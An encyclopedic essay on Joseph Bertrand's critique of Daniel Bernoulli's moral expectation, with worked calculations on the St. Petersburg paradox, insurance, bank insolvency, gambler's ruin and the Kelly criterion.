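# Joseph Bertrand's critique of moral expectation and the St. Petersburg paradox

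## The St. Petersburg game and Daniel Bernoulli's moral expectation

The St. Petersburg paradox is a problem in probability and rational choice about a coin-tossing game. The usual rule for pricing a gamble gives the game an infinite price, although hardly anyone would pay much to play. The best-known answer came from the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. He argued that the richer a person is, the less a given sum of money matters to him, and that a player should therefore weigh what the winnings would be worth to him, which stays finite, rather than their amount. French mathematicians called this way of valuing a gamble moral expectation and regularly included it in their treatises. Joseph Bertrand ridiculed it in his textbook *Calcul des probabilités* (1889).

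### The game and its price

A bank tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the bank pays the player 2ⁿ francs: 2 francs on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on without end. How much should the player pay to take part?

The classical rule values a game by its mathematical expectation, the sum of the possible gains, each multiplied by its probability. A game is equitable when each player's stake equals the expectation of what that player may receive. Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), justifies this by arguing that equal probabilities give an equal right to the sum hoped for, so the only equitable division is in proportion to the probabilities.

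Heads first appears on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ francs. The product is 1 franc for every n. If the players agree to stop after ten tosses, with no prize when all ten are tails, the equitable stake is 10 francs; if they stop after a hundred, it is 100 francs. If they set no limit, the sum is infinite and no finite stake is high enough. Yet few people would pay even 50 francs. Anyone who did would lose money unless the first five tosses all came up tails, which happens once in 32 games. Laplace thought that no reasonable man would risk even five francs.

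### From Basel to St. Petersburg

Nicolas Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, first posed the problem with a die, as the last of five problems he sent to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort on 9 September 1713. It asks what a player may expect if he receives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 coins and so on, depending on the throw on which a six first appears. Montmort replied that this only required summing a series. In the letters collected as *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (Bernoulli, 2013), Nicolas answered in February 1714 with a short calculation. If the player's expectation is x, he has a 1/6 chance of receiving one coin at once, and otherwise he faces the same game with every prize doubled, which is worth 2x. So x = (1 + 10x)/6, which gives x = −1/4, a negative price for a game in which the player can only gain. The method fails because the underlying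 series has no finite sum. Montmort promised an analysis, then asked for more time because he was "absent-minded and lazy".

In 1728 Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin toss. His first prize was 1 coin, where the modern convention is 2, and he remarked that no person of good sense would give 20 coins to play. He wrote to Nicolas that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible men value it by the use they can make of it. He tried two ways of calculating that use. The first put a ceiling on what any prize could be worth, and the second took the square root of the prize, which lowers the price of the game to about 2.9 coins.

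Nicolas passed the problem on to Daniel in October 1728 and had a draft of Daniel's theory by July 1731. Daniel was then a professor at the academy in St. Petersburg, which printed the finished paper in its proceedings in 1738. The paradox probably got its name from that journal, according to *On Specimen Theoriae Novae de Mensura Sortis of Daniel Bernoulli* (Modesti, 2024).

### Value as the logarithm of fortune

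Daniel Bernoulli's paper, translated into English in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, opens with a lottery ticket and discusses the St. Petersburg game only near the end. A very poor man holds a ticket that will bring him 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability, so its mathematical expectation is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thinks the poor man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000 ducats, but a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Since the ticket is the same for both men, the difference must lie in how useful money is to each of them.

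To measure that difference he makes one assumption. A very small gain is worth an amount proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to the fortune of the person who receives it. Compare a man who owns 100,000 ducats with one who owns 50,000: an extra ducat is worth twice as much to the second as to the first. Write x for the fortune, dx for the small gain and dy for its worth to the owner. Then

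dy = b · dx/x,

where b is a constant that drops out of every comparison. Adding up these small steps from a starting fortune a gives y = b · log(x/a). Value grows as the logarithm of fortune, so that each doubling of a fortune adds the same amount of value, from 100 ducats to 200 as much as from a million to two million.

The moral expectation of a gamble is then the average of the logarithms of the player's possible final fortunes, each weighted by its probability. The gamble's value in money is the fortune whose logarithm equals this average, minus what the player owned before. Bernoulli's Latin term means "mean utility". The phrase "moral expectation" appears in Cramer's letter, and Laplace later used it for the equivalent sum of money.

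The St. Petersburg game is easiest to work out for a player who owns nothing except the prize. With probability 1/2ⁿ his fortune will be 2ⁿ francs, whose logarithm is n · ln 2. The moral expectation is therefore ln 2 multiplied by the sum

S = 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …

Half of S is 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …, and subtracting this from S leaves 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. So S = 2, and the moral expectation is 2 ln 2 = ln 4, which makes the game worth 4 francs to this player. The prizes still double without limit, but their logarithms rise only by equal steps while the probabilities halve, so the series has a finite sum.

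A player with money of his own values the game more highly. Bernoulli gave values for players with four different fortunes. He set the first prize at 1 ducat, so all his prizes are half those in the modern game. The table compares his values with the results of multiplying out his formula. Its last column converts each case to prizes of 2ⁿ francs, which doubles both the fortune and the value.

| Fortune in ducats | Bernoulli's value in ducats | Calculated value in ducats | Same case with prizes of 2ⁿ francs |
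|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 exactly | 2 | worth 4 francs to a player with 0 |
| 10 | about 3 | 3.04 | worth 6.09 francs to a player with 20 |
| 100 | about 4 | 4.39 | worth 8.78 francs to a player with 200 |
| 1,000 | about 6 | 5.97 | worth 11.94 francs to a player with 2,000 |

His figures are right to the nearest ducat. Once a fortune is large, doubling it adds only about half a ducat to the value of the game. Bernoulli remarked that a man would need a tremendous fortune before it made sense to pay 20 ducats to play. By his formula, that fortune is close to 300 billion ducats.

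Assuming that the player owns nothing simplifies the calculation, but it is awkward because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Bernoulli avoided this difficulty by counting a person's earning power as part of his fortune, so that only someone starving to death owns nothing at all. For example, a beggar who takes in ten ducats a year would not accept fifty on condition that he never beg or earn money again. If he would accept a hundred, then his fortune is a hundred ducats.

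### Fair games and insurance

The logarithm also has a consequence for ordinary gambling, and this one provoked Bertrand most. Suppose two men own 100 ducats each, and each stakes 50 on the toss of a coin. The game is equal in money. Each man will end with either 50 ducats or 150, and the certain fortune with the same moral value is the square root of 50 × 150, a little under 87 ducats. By agreeing to play, each man has in effect lost more than 13 ducats. A player who owned 200 ducats and staked the same 50 would lose only a little over 6. This result, which Bernoulli called "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether", holds for every stake s and every fortune a, because the square root of (a − s)(a + s) is always less than a.

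Bernoulli also calculated the most a player should risk for an even chance of a given gain. A man with 100 ducats who has an even chance of winning another 100 should stake at most 50. The acceptable stake is always less than his whole fortune, however large the possible gain, and Bernoulli concluded that a man who risks everything he has "acts like a simpleton".

Bernoulli applies the same reasoning in reverse to insurance. Caius, a merchant in St. Petersburg, has goods in Amsterdam that will bring him 10,000 rubles if they arrive, but 5 ships in 100 sink on the way. The equitable premium would be 500 rubles, but nobody will insure the cargo for less than 800. If his other property is worth x rubles, insurance leaves him with x + 9,200 for certain. Without it, he has x + 10,000 with probability 19/20 and x with probability 1/20. The two prospects have equal moral value when x is about 5,043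 rubles, so Caius should buy the insurance if he has less than this and carry the risk himself if he has more. A similar calculation shows that the insurer needs a fortune of at least 14,243 rubles for the sale to be worthwhile. The contract can therefore increase the moral expectation of both the merchant and the insurer, even though its monetary terms favor the insurer.

Bernoulli last applies his theory to the division of risks. Sempronius has 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats' worth of goods abroad, which must come by sea, where one ship in ten is lost. The goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if they travel on one ship and 7,033 if they are split between two. Spreading them over more ships brings the value closer to their mathematical expectation of 7,200 ducats, but never above it.

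When Daniel sent him the draft, Nicolas Bernoulli called the theory most ingenious but denied that it solved the problem. In April 1732 he wrote that the question was how much one player justly owes another for the advantage he receives if the game is to be fair, not how much pleasure or distress the money brings. Two players who stake equal sums on equal conditions are playing fairly even if, by Daniel's reckoning, both are worse off. Nicolas agreed with the advice to divide one's risks. He pointed out that a thousand coins lent to a merchant who has one chance in ten of going bankrupt are worth 900, and that two loans of 500 to two such merchants are together worth the same. The second arrangement is wiser simply because the chance of losing everything falls from 1/10 to 1/100, and people knew this without any theory of utility.

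Daniel Bernoulli reported this objection more mildly in the printed paper, as a remark that a judge who must value a player's prospects in equity is in a different position from the player himself. He believed he had already dealt with it in his opening pages, which contrast a judge's ruling with deliberation and announce rules by which anyone could estimate his prospects in light of his own finances. By his own account, the theory was a guide for the player. But he also offered it as a replacement for the old rule of valuation, and he continued to call games that were equal under the old rule a loss to both sides. The two cousins had separated the fair price of a game from the prudence of playing it more than 150 years before Bertrand took up the question.

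### A chapter in the French treatises

Economists took almost no notice of the 1738 paper for more than a century, as Modesti records. It received much more attention from French probabilists, thanks to Laplace, who devoted a chapter of his *Théorie analytique des probabilités* (1812), *De l'espérance morale*, to moral expectation. Laplace restated Bernoulli's assumption as k · dx/x, and called a person's wealth his physical fortune and its logarithmic value his moral fortune. He then proved in general form much of what Bernoulli had shown by example. Bernard Bru traces these borrowings in his notes to the French translation of Bernoulli's paper, *Esquisse d'une théorie nouvelle de mesure du sort* (1985). Laplace showed that the equal game is disadvantageous at any odds. He also proved that the moral value of a cargo approaches its mathematical expectation as the merchant divides it among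 more ships, which Bernoulli had claimed without proof. For life annuities, he found that two people do better to invest jointly, with the pension passing to the survivor, and he urged governments to encourage such schemes.

Laplace also recalculated the St. Petersburg game, with prizes of 2ⁿ francs. A player who begins with 107.89 francs can prudently stake 7.89, and one who begins with 208.78 can stake 8.78. These are prices the player pays from his own fortune, whereas the values in the table above are for a player who already holds the right to play. The two hardly differ for fortunes of this size.

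Writing for readers without mathematics, Laplace made Bernoulli's assumption the tenth of his general principles of probability and used it to condemn public lotteries, which pay out even less than an equitable game would. He wrote that the moral advantage of a sum depends on a thousand circumstances that are often hard to define, and that the logarithm is only a rule that "will serve in many cases". The harm in equal games and the benefit of dividing risks follow from any measure of value in which each further franc counts for less than the one before, not only from the logarithm.

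Siméon-Denis Poisson continued the tradition. The first chapter of his 1837 treatise defines both mathematical and moral expectation, and again measures a very small gain by its ratio to the recipient's fortune. However, he explained the St. Petersburg game by the bank's limited means. Bru's notes to the *Esquisse* mention numerous critics of the insurance calculation, including the mathematician and economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot. Still, by the 1880s French students of probability learned moral expectation as settled doctrine, backed by Laplace's authority.

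That authority did not impress Joseph Bertrand (1822–1900), permanent secretary of the Academy of Sciences and a dominant figure at the École polytechnique and the Collège de France. When a new edition of Laplace's treatise appeared, he mocked the book as unreadable and useless, as Bru, Bru and Eid recount in *Une introduction analytique à la Théorie analytique* (2012). His own *Calcul des probabilités*, which takes its epigraph from Daniel Bernoulli, is a lecturer's book with little analysis and many striking images. In *Les leçons de calcul des probabilités de Joseph Bertrand*, Bru judges it probably the most discussed and most copied teaching text on the subject between 1888 and 1940.

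## Bertrand's case against moral expectation: a fair price is not advice

Bertrand attacked moral expectation in two places in the *Calcul des probabilités*: the preface, "Les lois du hasard" ("The Laws of Chance"), and the chapter on expectation. Both texts include material he had already published. Bru records that the preface first appeared in April 1884 in the *Revue des deux mondes*, a magazine for general readers. Bertrand also reused, word for word, passages on the St. Petersburg paradox from a review of Laplace he had published in November 1887. The American mathematician Ellery W. Davis (1891), in a review also titled *Calcul des probabilités*, translated the sharpest passages into English and admired the preface for running to more than forty pages without an algebraic symbol. The lack of algebra matters here because Bertrand gives no calculation with his most famous joke against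 Bernoulli.

### An equitable game can be a foolish one

"You play, that is the hypothesis," Bertrand writes in the chapter on expectation, in Davis's translation. "Are you foolish or wise to do so? The question is not put." The mathematician uses the classical rule to find the stakes that would put two people on equal terms once they have decided to play, not to judge whether they should play.

Bertrand gives the example of Peter, who owns 100,000 francs and wants a chance at 100 million. The geometer coolly replies that nothing is easier, and that if the game is fair, Peter will have 999 chances in 1,000 of losing everything he has. These are the odds because a stake of 100,000 francs equals the mathematical expectation of a 100-million-franc prize when the probability of winning is 1/1,000.

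This bet is fair in Laplace's sense. He described the equitable share as the sum a player ought to receive when the players do not wish to run the risk. Suppose Peter has paid his stake and both sides then agree to call off the draw. His one chance in a thousand of winning 100 million francs entitles him to 100,000 francs, which is what he put in, so neither side can complain. Laplace added that this division is the only equitable one "when all strange circumstances are eliminated", and the size of Peter's fortune is presumably one of those circumstances.

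Bertrand worked in a French tradition that treated a wager as a contract with a just price. Vatin (2002), in *Juste jeu et juste prix*, describes the version taught by Claude-Lucien Bergery (1787–1863), an engineer and economist who wanted schools to teach probability because of its importance for insurance and lotteries. Vatin connects Bergery's "just game" with medieval casuistry, a form of case-by-case moral reasoning where he locates the foundations of probability theory. A just price of this kind protects the two parties from each other but does not stop Peter from making an unwise bet.

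Peter's case is a poor objection to Bernoulli, however, because the bet is also a bad one by moral expectation, under which a man should never stake his whole fortune. Suppose that after paying the stake Peter still has his ability to earn a living, worth 10,000 francs. He then has 999 chances in 1,000 of being left with 10,000 francs and one chance of owning 100,010,000. The certain fortune with the same moral value is 10,000 × 10,001^(1/1000), or about 10,093 francs, so Peter has paid 100,000 francs for a ticket worth about 93 francs to him. Bernoulli and Bertrand agree that he is a fool, and the mistake lies in taking "equitable" as encouragement to bet.

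The distinction also removes part of the St. Petersburg paradox. *Borel et la martingale de Saint-Pétersbourg* (Bru, Bru and Chung, 1999) describes the paradox as common sense defying mathematics. Common sense and mathematics conflict here only if a fair price must also be a price worth paying. Without that assumption, a player can accept the calculation and still decline to play.

Two difficulties remain. The game still has no equitable price, because the bank's expected payout exceeds any finite stake. Bertrand also does not tell a player how much to pay, saying only that the question lies outside the calculation. Bernoulli was trying to answer that question, so Bertrand needed a separate argument to show that Bernoulli had failed.

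### Peter's dinner and Paul's thousand francs

Bertrand's preface includes a conversation between Peter, now a poor man, and Paul. Peter proposes a game of cards in which Paul must pay three francs for Peter's dinner if Peter wins. "Meal for meal," Paul replies. His own supper costs twenty francs, so Peter should pay twenty if he loses. Peter is terrified, because if he loses twenty francs today he cannot dine tomorrow, whereas Paul could lose a thousand and still dine. Peter therefore proposes that Paul put up a thousand francs against his twenty, and says that, according to Daniel Bernoulli, Paul will still have the advantage.

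Davis called this a *reductio ad absurdum* of Bernoulli's theory. That would be correct if the theory implied that Paul should accept, which is easy to check.

Suppose that the two men are equally likely to win. Let w be Peter's fortune in francs and g the gain that would just make it worth his while to risk 20. By Bernoulli's rule, Peter breaks even when

(w − 20)(w + g) = w²,

which gives g = 20w/(w − 20). The table shows how quickly the required gain falls as his fortune rises.

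| Peter's fortune in francs | Gain he needs for risking 20 francs |
|---|---|
| 20.41 | about 1,000 |
| 21 | 420 |
| 23 | 153.33 |
| 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 20.41 |

By his own account, Peter's dinner costs three francs and he could not buy it after losing twenty, so he has less than 23 francs. On those figures he is right to reject Paul's terms and to want more than 153 francs for the risk. A demand for 1,000 makes sense only if losing would leave him with about 41 centimes.

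Paul's side of the bargain is another matter. If his fortune is W, he will end with either W + 20 or W − 1,000, and

(W + 20)(W − 1,000) = W² − 980W − 20,000,

which is less than W² for every possible fortune. With 100,000 francs, Paul would be exactly as well off taking the bet as he would be with a certain 99,509, so the bet costs him about 491 francs. If he were a millionaire it would still cost him a little over 490, which is the average loss in plain money. No amount of wealth makes the terms good for him. With 100,000 francs, he would have to win about 98 games in 100 before Bernoulli's rule advised him to play. Peter's claim about Daniel Bernoulli is simply false.

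The argument sounds plausible because Peter compares Paul's loss with his own. If Paul is more than fifty times as rich as Peter, a thousand francs is a smaller share of Paul's fortune than twenty francs is of Peter's, so it is the smaller loss on Bernoulli's logarithmic scale. Peter calls this an advantage, but Bernoulli's rule weighs a man's possible losses only against his own possible gains.

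The joke might also rest on reading moral expectation as a replacement for the classical rule for setting fair stakes. On this reading the theory does fail, because at even odds each player needs the other to put up more than he does, so no stakes satisfy both. One could improvise a rule that sets the stakes so that both men suffer the same moral harm. If Peter has 100 francs and Paul has 5,000, Paul should then put up about 24.88 francs against Peter's 20, which is still far less than a thousand.

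Bertrand probably had stakes in mind, judging by another sketch in the preface, which satirizes the Marquis de Condorcet's calculation of the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. "The theory fixes the stakes," Bertrand writes. Paul receives a franc from Peter each morning that the sun rises and will pay a million if it does not. As the sunrises accumulate, Paul conscientiously raises his stake. Peter keeps paying, and finally takes Paul north across the Arctic Circle, where the sun stays below the horizon for a month and Paul loses 30 million francs. Bertrand turns a formula into a contract and holds someone to it. The satire is fair here because the formula does determine an equitable bet. The dinner conversation treats moral expectation the same way, but there Bertrand first had to turn moral expectation into a rule for contracts.

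### Whether Bernoulli invited the misreading

Bernoulli's examples show how he meant the rule to work. In the insurance case he took the market premium as given, rather than deriving it from the fortunes of Caius and the insurer, and advised each separately according to his own fortune. If he had applied the same procedure to the card game, he would have taken the stakes as proposed and advised Paul not to play.

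Still, Daniel Bernoulli gave Bertrand some basis for his criticism. He explained the logarithm by comparing a richer man with a poorer one, and Peter's plea is an exaggerated version of that comparison. He also offered his theory as a replacement for a rule of equity, despite his cousin Nicolas's objection.

The French treatises were more careful. Laplace reserved the word "equitable" for the classical rule and kept moral expectation as a separate principle. But he used "advantage" in discussing both, and students who learned that an equal game is disadvantageous to both sides could easily conclude that something was wrong with its terms. Peter's "you will still have the advantage" plays on this ambiguity. The dialogue misrepresents the theory in the treatises, though it is a fair warning about their vocabulary.

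Bertrand's example also supports a better argument than the one he drew from it. The poorer Peter says he is, the better his bargaining position. If stakes depended on fortunes, every player would have a reason to plead poverty, and nobody could check the terms without examining the other's accounts. By contrast, two strangers can agree on a fair stake for a coin toss without knowing anything about each other. This is a good reason to keep moral expectation out of contracts, but it doesn't count against Bernoulli's use of it, in which a man applies the rule to his own fortune and has no one to deceive.

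The contrast is sharpest for coins and cards, because outside games of chance the equitable price also depends on what each person knows. Bertrand recognized this. Elsewhere in the book, he asks for the probability that the forty-year-old King of Siam will live another ten years. The answer is different for us than for someone who has consulted the king's doctor, and very different for conspirators who plan to strangle him tomorrow. An insurer and a shipowner may likewise know different things about a ship. To set an equitable price, they must agree on a probability, which may be no easier than agreeing on a fortune.

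### A classic that nobody uses

Bertrand's last charge is that the theory is useless. He writes that moral expectation has become classic, and that the word has never been used more exactly, since people have studied the theory, commented on it and developed it in justly famous works. But "no one ever has made or ever can make any use of it".

Bertrand's critique of moral expectation was part of a wider campaign. Bru (2012), in *Introduction au Compte-Rendu de Joseph Bertrand*, explains that in the 1887 review Bertrand used moral expectation, together with Laplace's calculations about the reliability of court judgments, as a final proof that Laplace's theory was "extravagant" as well as outdated. Bertrand thought mathematics belonged in mechanics but not in economics or the moral sciences. This became the Academy's official view, and Henri Poincaré, his most brilliant pupil, shared it on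 probability and moral questions. Bru considers the review superficial and astonishingly unjust. He also observes that Bertrand published it when Laplace's old defenders were dead and it was no longer risky to do so.

The charge combines a claim about the past with a prediction. The claim about the past was hard to dispute in 1889. Caius, Sempronius and Laplace's annuitants were worked examples, and the treatises contained few cases of real merchants using logarithms to decide whether to insure a ship. The prediction rested on Bertrand's general conviction about the limits of mathematics, and it turned out to be wrong.

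In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (second edition, 1947), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose choices among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the probability-weighted average of some measure of value, which economists call expected utility. Moral expectation is the special case in which this measure is the logarithm of the person's fortune. The economics of insurance now begins with a calculation like the one Bernoulli made for Caius. A buyer for whom each additional franc matters less will pay more than the equitable premium, and the excess covers the insurer's costs and profit.

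The logarithm itself found a use in deciding how much to bet. John L. Kelly, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, considered a gambler who has an edge and can bet repeatedly in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Suppose he wins each even-money bet with probability p and always stakes a fraction f of his current fortune. A win multiplies his fortune by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run of bets, the logarithm of his fortune therefore grows at an average rate per bet of

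p · ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f),

which is largest when f = 2p − 1. With a 60 percent chance of winning, he should bet 20 percent of what he has. If he wins 60 of the next 100 bets, his fortune grows about seven and a half times. If he stakes half his fortune each time and wins just as often, he ends with about 3 percent of what he started with, although every bet was in his favor. When p is 1/2 the formula tells him to stake nothing, which is Bernoulli's verdict on equal games.

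Gamblers and investors have used Kelly's rule ever since, so Bertrand's "ever can" was wrong. But Kelly did not vindicate Bernoulli's reasoning. He stressed that his logarithm had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. It appears because gains and losses multiply over a series of bets, and logarithms turn that multiplication into a sum, to which the law of large numbers applies. A man offered the St. Petersburg game only once has no such series ahead of him, so to use the logarithm he would need Bernoulli's reason, which is about how he values money.

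### Which curve, and whose fortune

Bernoulli's assumption about the worth of a small gain is plausible, but so are similar assumptions. Under Gabriel Cramer's square root, the worth of a small gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the fortune instead of to the fortune itself. The two assumptions can lead to very different decisions in practice. Repeating the insurance calculation with square roots lowers the fortune below which Caius should insure from about 5,043 rubles to about 537. A merchant with 2,000 rubles should therefore insure under Bernoulli's assumption but not under Cramer's, and Bernoulli's paper gives him no basis for choosing between them.

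Peter's card game shows the same disagreement. Suppose he has exactly twenty francs and can stake them all at even odds. Under the logarithmic formula, no prize is large enough to justify the bet, while under the square-root formula a gain of sixty francs is enough.

Later economists dealt with this by inferring the curve from each person's choices. That makes the theory flexible enough to describe many people, but weakens it as advice. A merchant deciding whether to insure learns little from a curve fitted to his earlier insurance decisions, unless he trusts those decisions more than the one he is making now. He can still use the theory to check whether his choices are consistent, which is useful but much less than Bernoulli promised.

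The other weak point is the fortune that goes into the formula, which Bernoulli defines to include earning power. If Peter counts only the 21 francs in his pocket, he needs a possible gain of 420 francs to risk 20 of them. If his fortune, including his ability to work, comes to 1,000 francs, he needs a gain of only 20 francs and 41 centimes. Bernoulli's definition supports the second figure, but Peter cannot buy tomorrow's dinner with earning power if his wages come at the end of the month. The rule doesn't specify which of these sums is his fortune, so he has to decide before he can apply it.

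## Whether the prize can be paid and what the player can lose

A player may turn down the St. Petersburg game because he does not expect to be paid, a reason that does not depend on how he values money. If heads first came up on the hundredth toss, the bank would owe 2¹⁰⁰ francs. In silver coins of five grams each, that prize would weigh about a thousand times as much as the Earth.

There is evidence that Bertrand rejected the insolvency answer to the paradox, although some accounts credit him with it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes attributes the answer to Poisson and Condorcet and rejects it. He argues that we can imagine a bank able to keep such a promise, even if it strains the imagination. He adds that, as Bertrand had pointed out, the stakes could be grains of sand or molecules of hydrogen instead of coins. Keynes is paraphrasing Bertrand here,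 and Davis's review, which translates several of Bertrand's other remarks on the paradox, does not mention solvency, so the attribution rests on a secondary account. If Keynes reported him correctly, Bertrand raised the bank's limited means only to dismiss them as a solution.

### A bank with a limited fortune

The French mathematician Alexis Fontaine had already proposed the insolvency answer in 1754, and Poisson applied it to prizes of 2ⁿ francs in *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements* (1837, English translation 2019). If the person paying the prizes owns b francs, the player can never receive more than b francs, however long the run of tails.

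Suppose b is exactly 2ᵏ. Each of the first k prizes contributes one franc to the mathematical expectation, as before. If the first k tosses all come up tails, which has probability 1/2ᵏ, the bank pays out its whole fortune of 2ᵏ francs, and this contributes one more franc. The expectation is therefore k + 1 francs. If b is between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹, the last contribution is b/2ᵏ, so the expectation is k + b/2ᵏ.

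| Bank's fortune | Equitable stake | Chance that the prize exceeds the fortune |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 francs | 10.95 francs | 1 in 512 |
| 1 million francs | 20.91 francs | 1 in 524,288 |
| 2³⁰ francs, about 1.07 billion | 31 francs | 1 in 1.07 billion |
| 1 trillion francs | 40.82 francs | 1 in 550 billion |

Doubling the bank's fortune adds only one franc to the stake. The infinite price therefore depends entirely on prizes that nobody could pay.

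If the bank has only a million francs, the fair price is 20.91 francs, which is still more than most people would offer. A player who pays it loses money unless the first four tosses all come up tails, so he loses 15 times in 16. The bank's limit makes the fair price finite but doesn't explain why a player would refuse to pay it. That takes either Bernoulli's logarithmic valuation of money or Bertrand's reminder that calling a price fair doesn't mean recommending that anyone pay it.

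The change of unit attributed to Bertrand makes default less likely. A gram of hydrogen holds about 3 × 10²³ molecules, or roughly 2⁷⁸. If the bank owns one gram and pays in molecules, it can cover the prize unless the first 77 tosses are all tails. But the equitable stake is then about 79 molecules, which nobody would hesitate to pay. Smaller units let the same bank cover more of the possible prizes, but they also make the stake and each prize worth less. For example, if a bank with a million francs pays in centimes, the equitable stake drops from 20.91 francs to about 27 centimes.

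The paradox requires a stake that the player would mind losing. For the equitable stake to be even one gram of hydrogen, the bank would need about 2 raised to the power 3 × 10²³ molecules, so the insolvency problem returns in a worse form. Changing the unit therefore does not make the game practical to offer. The change works better as a point about logic, because the bank's fortune is not part of the rule of mathematical expectation, and anyone who thinks the rule is wrong in principle can imagine a bank of any size.

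### How far to trust the offer

A player rarely knows how much the bank owns, and he may have other reasons to distrust its promises. Let qₙ be the credibility of the nth prize, meaning the probability that the bank would pay it if it fell due. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that a bank that defaults pays nothing. The nth prize then contributes

(1/2ⁿ) · 2ⁿ · qₙ = qₙ

to the expectation, and the game is worth q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … francs. If the player's only doubt is about the size of the bank's fortune, this sum is the average number of prizes that the bank could pay in full.

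Suppose that the first prize has credibility 0.9 and each later prize is 10 percent less credible than the one before. The game is then worth 9 francs. Its value is finite only if credibility falls toward zero quickly enough. If the nth prize has credibility qₙ = 1/n, the hundredth prize has only one chance in a hundred of being paid, yet the sum still grows without limit. The growth is very slow, and the first million prizes together contribute about 14.4 francs.

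Any fixed chance that the bank is unlimited, however small, also makes the price infinite. Suppose a player is almost sure that the bank has an ordinary fortune, but allows one chance in a billion that it can pay anything. Then every qₙ is at least one billionth, so the sum is infinite. The possibility of an unlimited bank adds only one franc over the first billion prizes, so nearly all of this infinite value comes from runs of tails too long for anyone ever to see.

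This result complicates a well-known reply by the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he said that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar, because he pretends to have an unlimited bank. This is sensible advice for someone actually offered the game, but strong suspicion is not enough to resolve the paradox. A player who thinks the offer is almost certainly a lie still gets an infinite price if he leaves any fixed chance that it is true. He must rule out an unlimited bank altogether, and his trust that larger and larger prizes will be paid must also fall fast enough for the sum to be finite.

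Defenders of the paradox can reply that a thought experiment may stipulate an honest bank. The question then is whether mathematical expectation is the right guide when trust is not in doubt, and Jeffrey's remark does not help answer it. But the stipulation has to cover the player's beliefs as well as the facts. If the bank is honest and has unlimited funds but the player has good reason to doubt it, he can still refuse a high price without contradicting the expectation rule. The paradox therefore requires him to be certain of something that no real player could be certain of, and we can reasonably question how much our intuitions about real bets are worth in such a case.

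### A player who plays until he is ruined

Bertrand's treatment of the player's limited means is easier to establish. According to Davis, he held that any gambler who plays an equitable game for long enough will inevitably be ruined. In *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale*, Bru, Bru and Chung (2009) trace this result to the physicist André-Marie Ampère, who proved it in 1802. Laplace restated it, and Bertrand built his chapter on the ruin of gamblers around it.

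Davis gives the conclusion without Bertrand's proof, but a short argument establishes it. Suppose a player with m francs tosses a fair coin for equal stakes against an opponent with unlimited funds. Sooner or later he will either lose his m francs or double them, and because the game is equitable, the two are equally likely. If he doubles them, he faces the same even odds of doubling or losing 2m francs, then 4m, and so on. His chance of completing k doublings is 1/2ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows, so his ruin is certain.

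The argument depends on the opponent having unlimited funds. If the player starts with m francs and the opponent with M, and they play until one of them has everything, the player's chance of winning is m/(m + M), because a fair game keeps his average fortune at m. A man who brings 100 francs against a million has about one chance in 10,000 of winning it all.

Ruin can take a long time. According to Davis, when players toss for a franc at a time, 624,000 tosses are needed for a 0.9 probability that "one player or the other" loses 100 francs. This description cannot be right, because about 20,600 tosses are enough if each player starts with 100 francs. It takes about 633,000 tosses to reach the same probability that one particular player loses 100 francs to an opponent who cannot be ruined, so Bertrand probably calculated that case.

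In that case the average time to ruin is actually infinite, even though ruin is certain. To see why, suppose again that the player stakes one franc on each toss. If he has x francs and is waiting to reach either 0 or 2m, the average number of tosses still to come is

x(2m − x).

This expression is zero at both end points, as it should be. Between them, it is one more than the average of its values at x − 1 and x + 1, and the extra one counts the toss the player is about to make. A player who starts with m francs therefore takes m² tosses on average to either double his money or lose it all.

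The next stage, from 2m to either 0 or 4m, takes 4m² tosses on average, but he has only one chance in two of reaching it. The stage after that takes 16m², and he reaches it with probability 1/4. Each doubling of his fortune makes the next stage four times as long but only half as likely to happen, so the average length of play is

m² + (1/2) · 4m² + (1/4) · 16m² + … = m²(1 + 2 + 4 + …),

which has no finite limit. In the St. Petersburg game every term of the corresponding sum is 1, whereas here the terms themselves double.

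### A franc a toss

Bertrand used this result to construct another game with an infinite price. In the version Davis reports, a player starts with one franc, stakes a franc on each toss, and also receives one franc per toss until he is ruined. His mathematical expectation is infinite because the average number of tosses is infinite. The bibliography *Joseph Louis François Bertrand* lists a note he published in 1887 on "a paradox analogous to the St. Petersburg problem", which was probably about this game.

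This game is much less strange than the St. Petersburg game. No single payment is larger than a franc, so it resembles a wage or an annuity. Half the time, the player loses his franc on the first toss and the game ends. But long games are much more common than large St. Petersburg prizes, as the table shows.

| Player receives more than | St. Petersburg game | One franc per toss until ruin |
|---|---|---|
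| 100 francs | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 francs | 0.012% | 0.80% |
| 1 million francs | 0.00019% | 0.080% |

This makes Bertrand's game a harder test for the finite-bank answer. Suppose the person paying the wage has a million francs, enough for a million tosses, and stops when the money runs out, while the player's opponent can cover every bet. With a limit of N tosses, the expectation is about 1.6 times the square root of N, so the equitable price is about 1,595 francs. With the same bank, the equitable price of the St. Petersburg game is only 20.91 francs. A player who paid 1,595 francs for Bertrand's game would lose money about 98 times in 100, and few people would accept those terms. The price also doesn't depend on games too long for anyone to play, since a million tosses take 58 days at one toss every five seconds.

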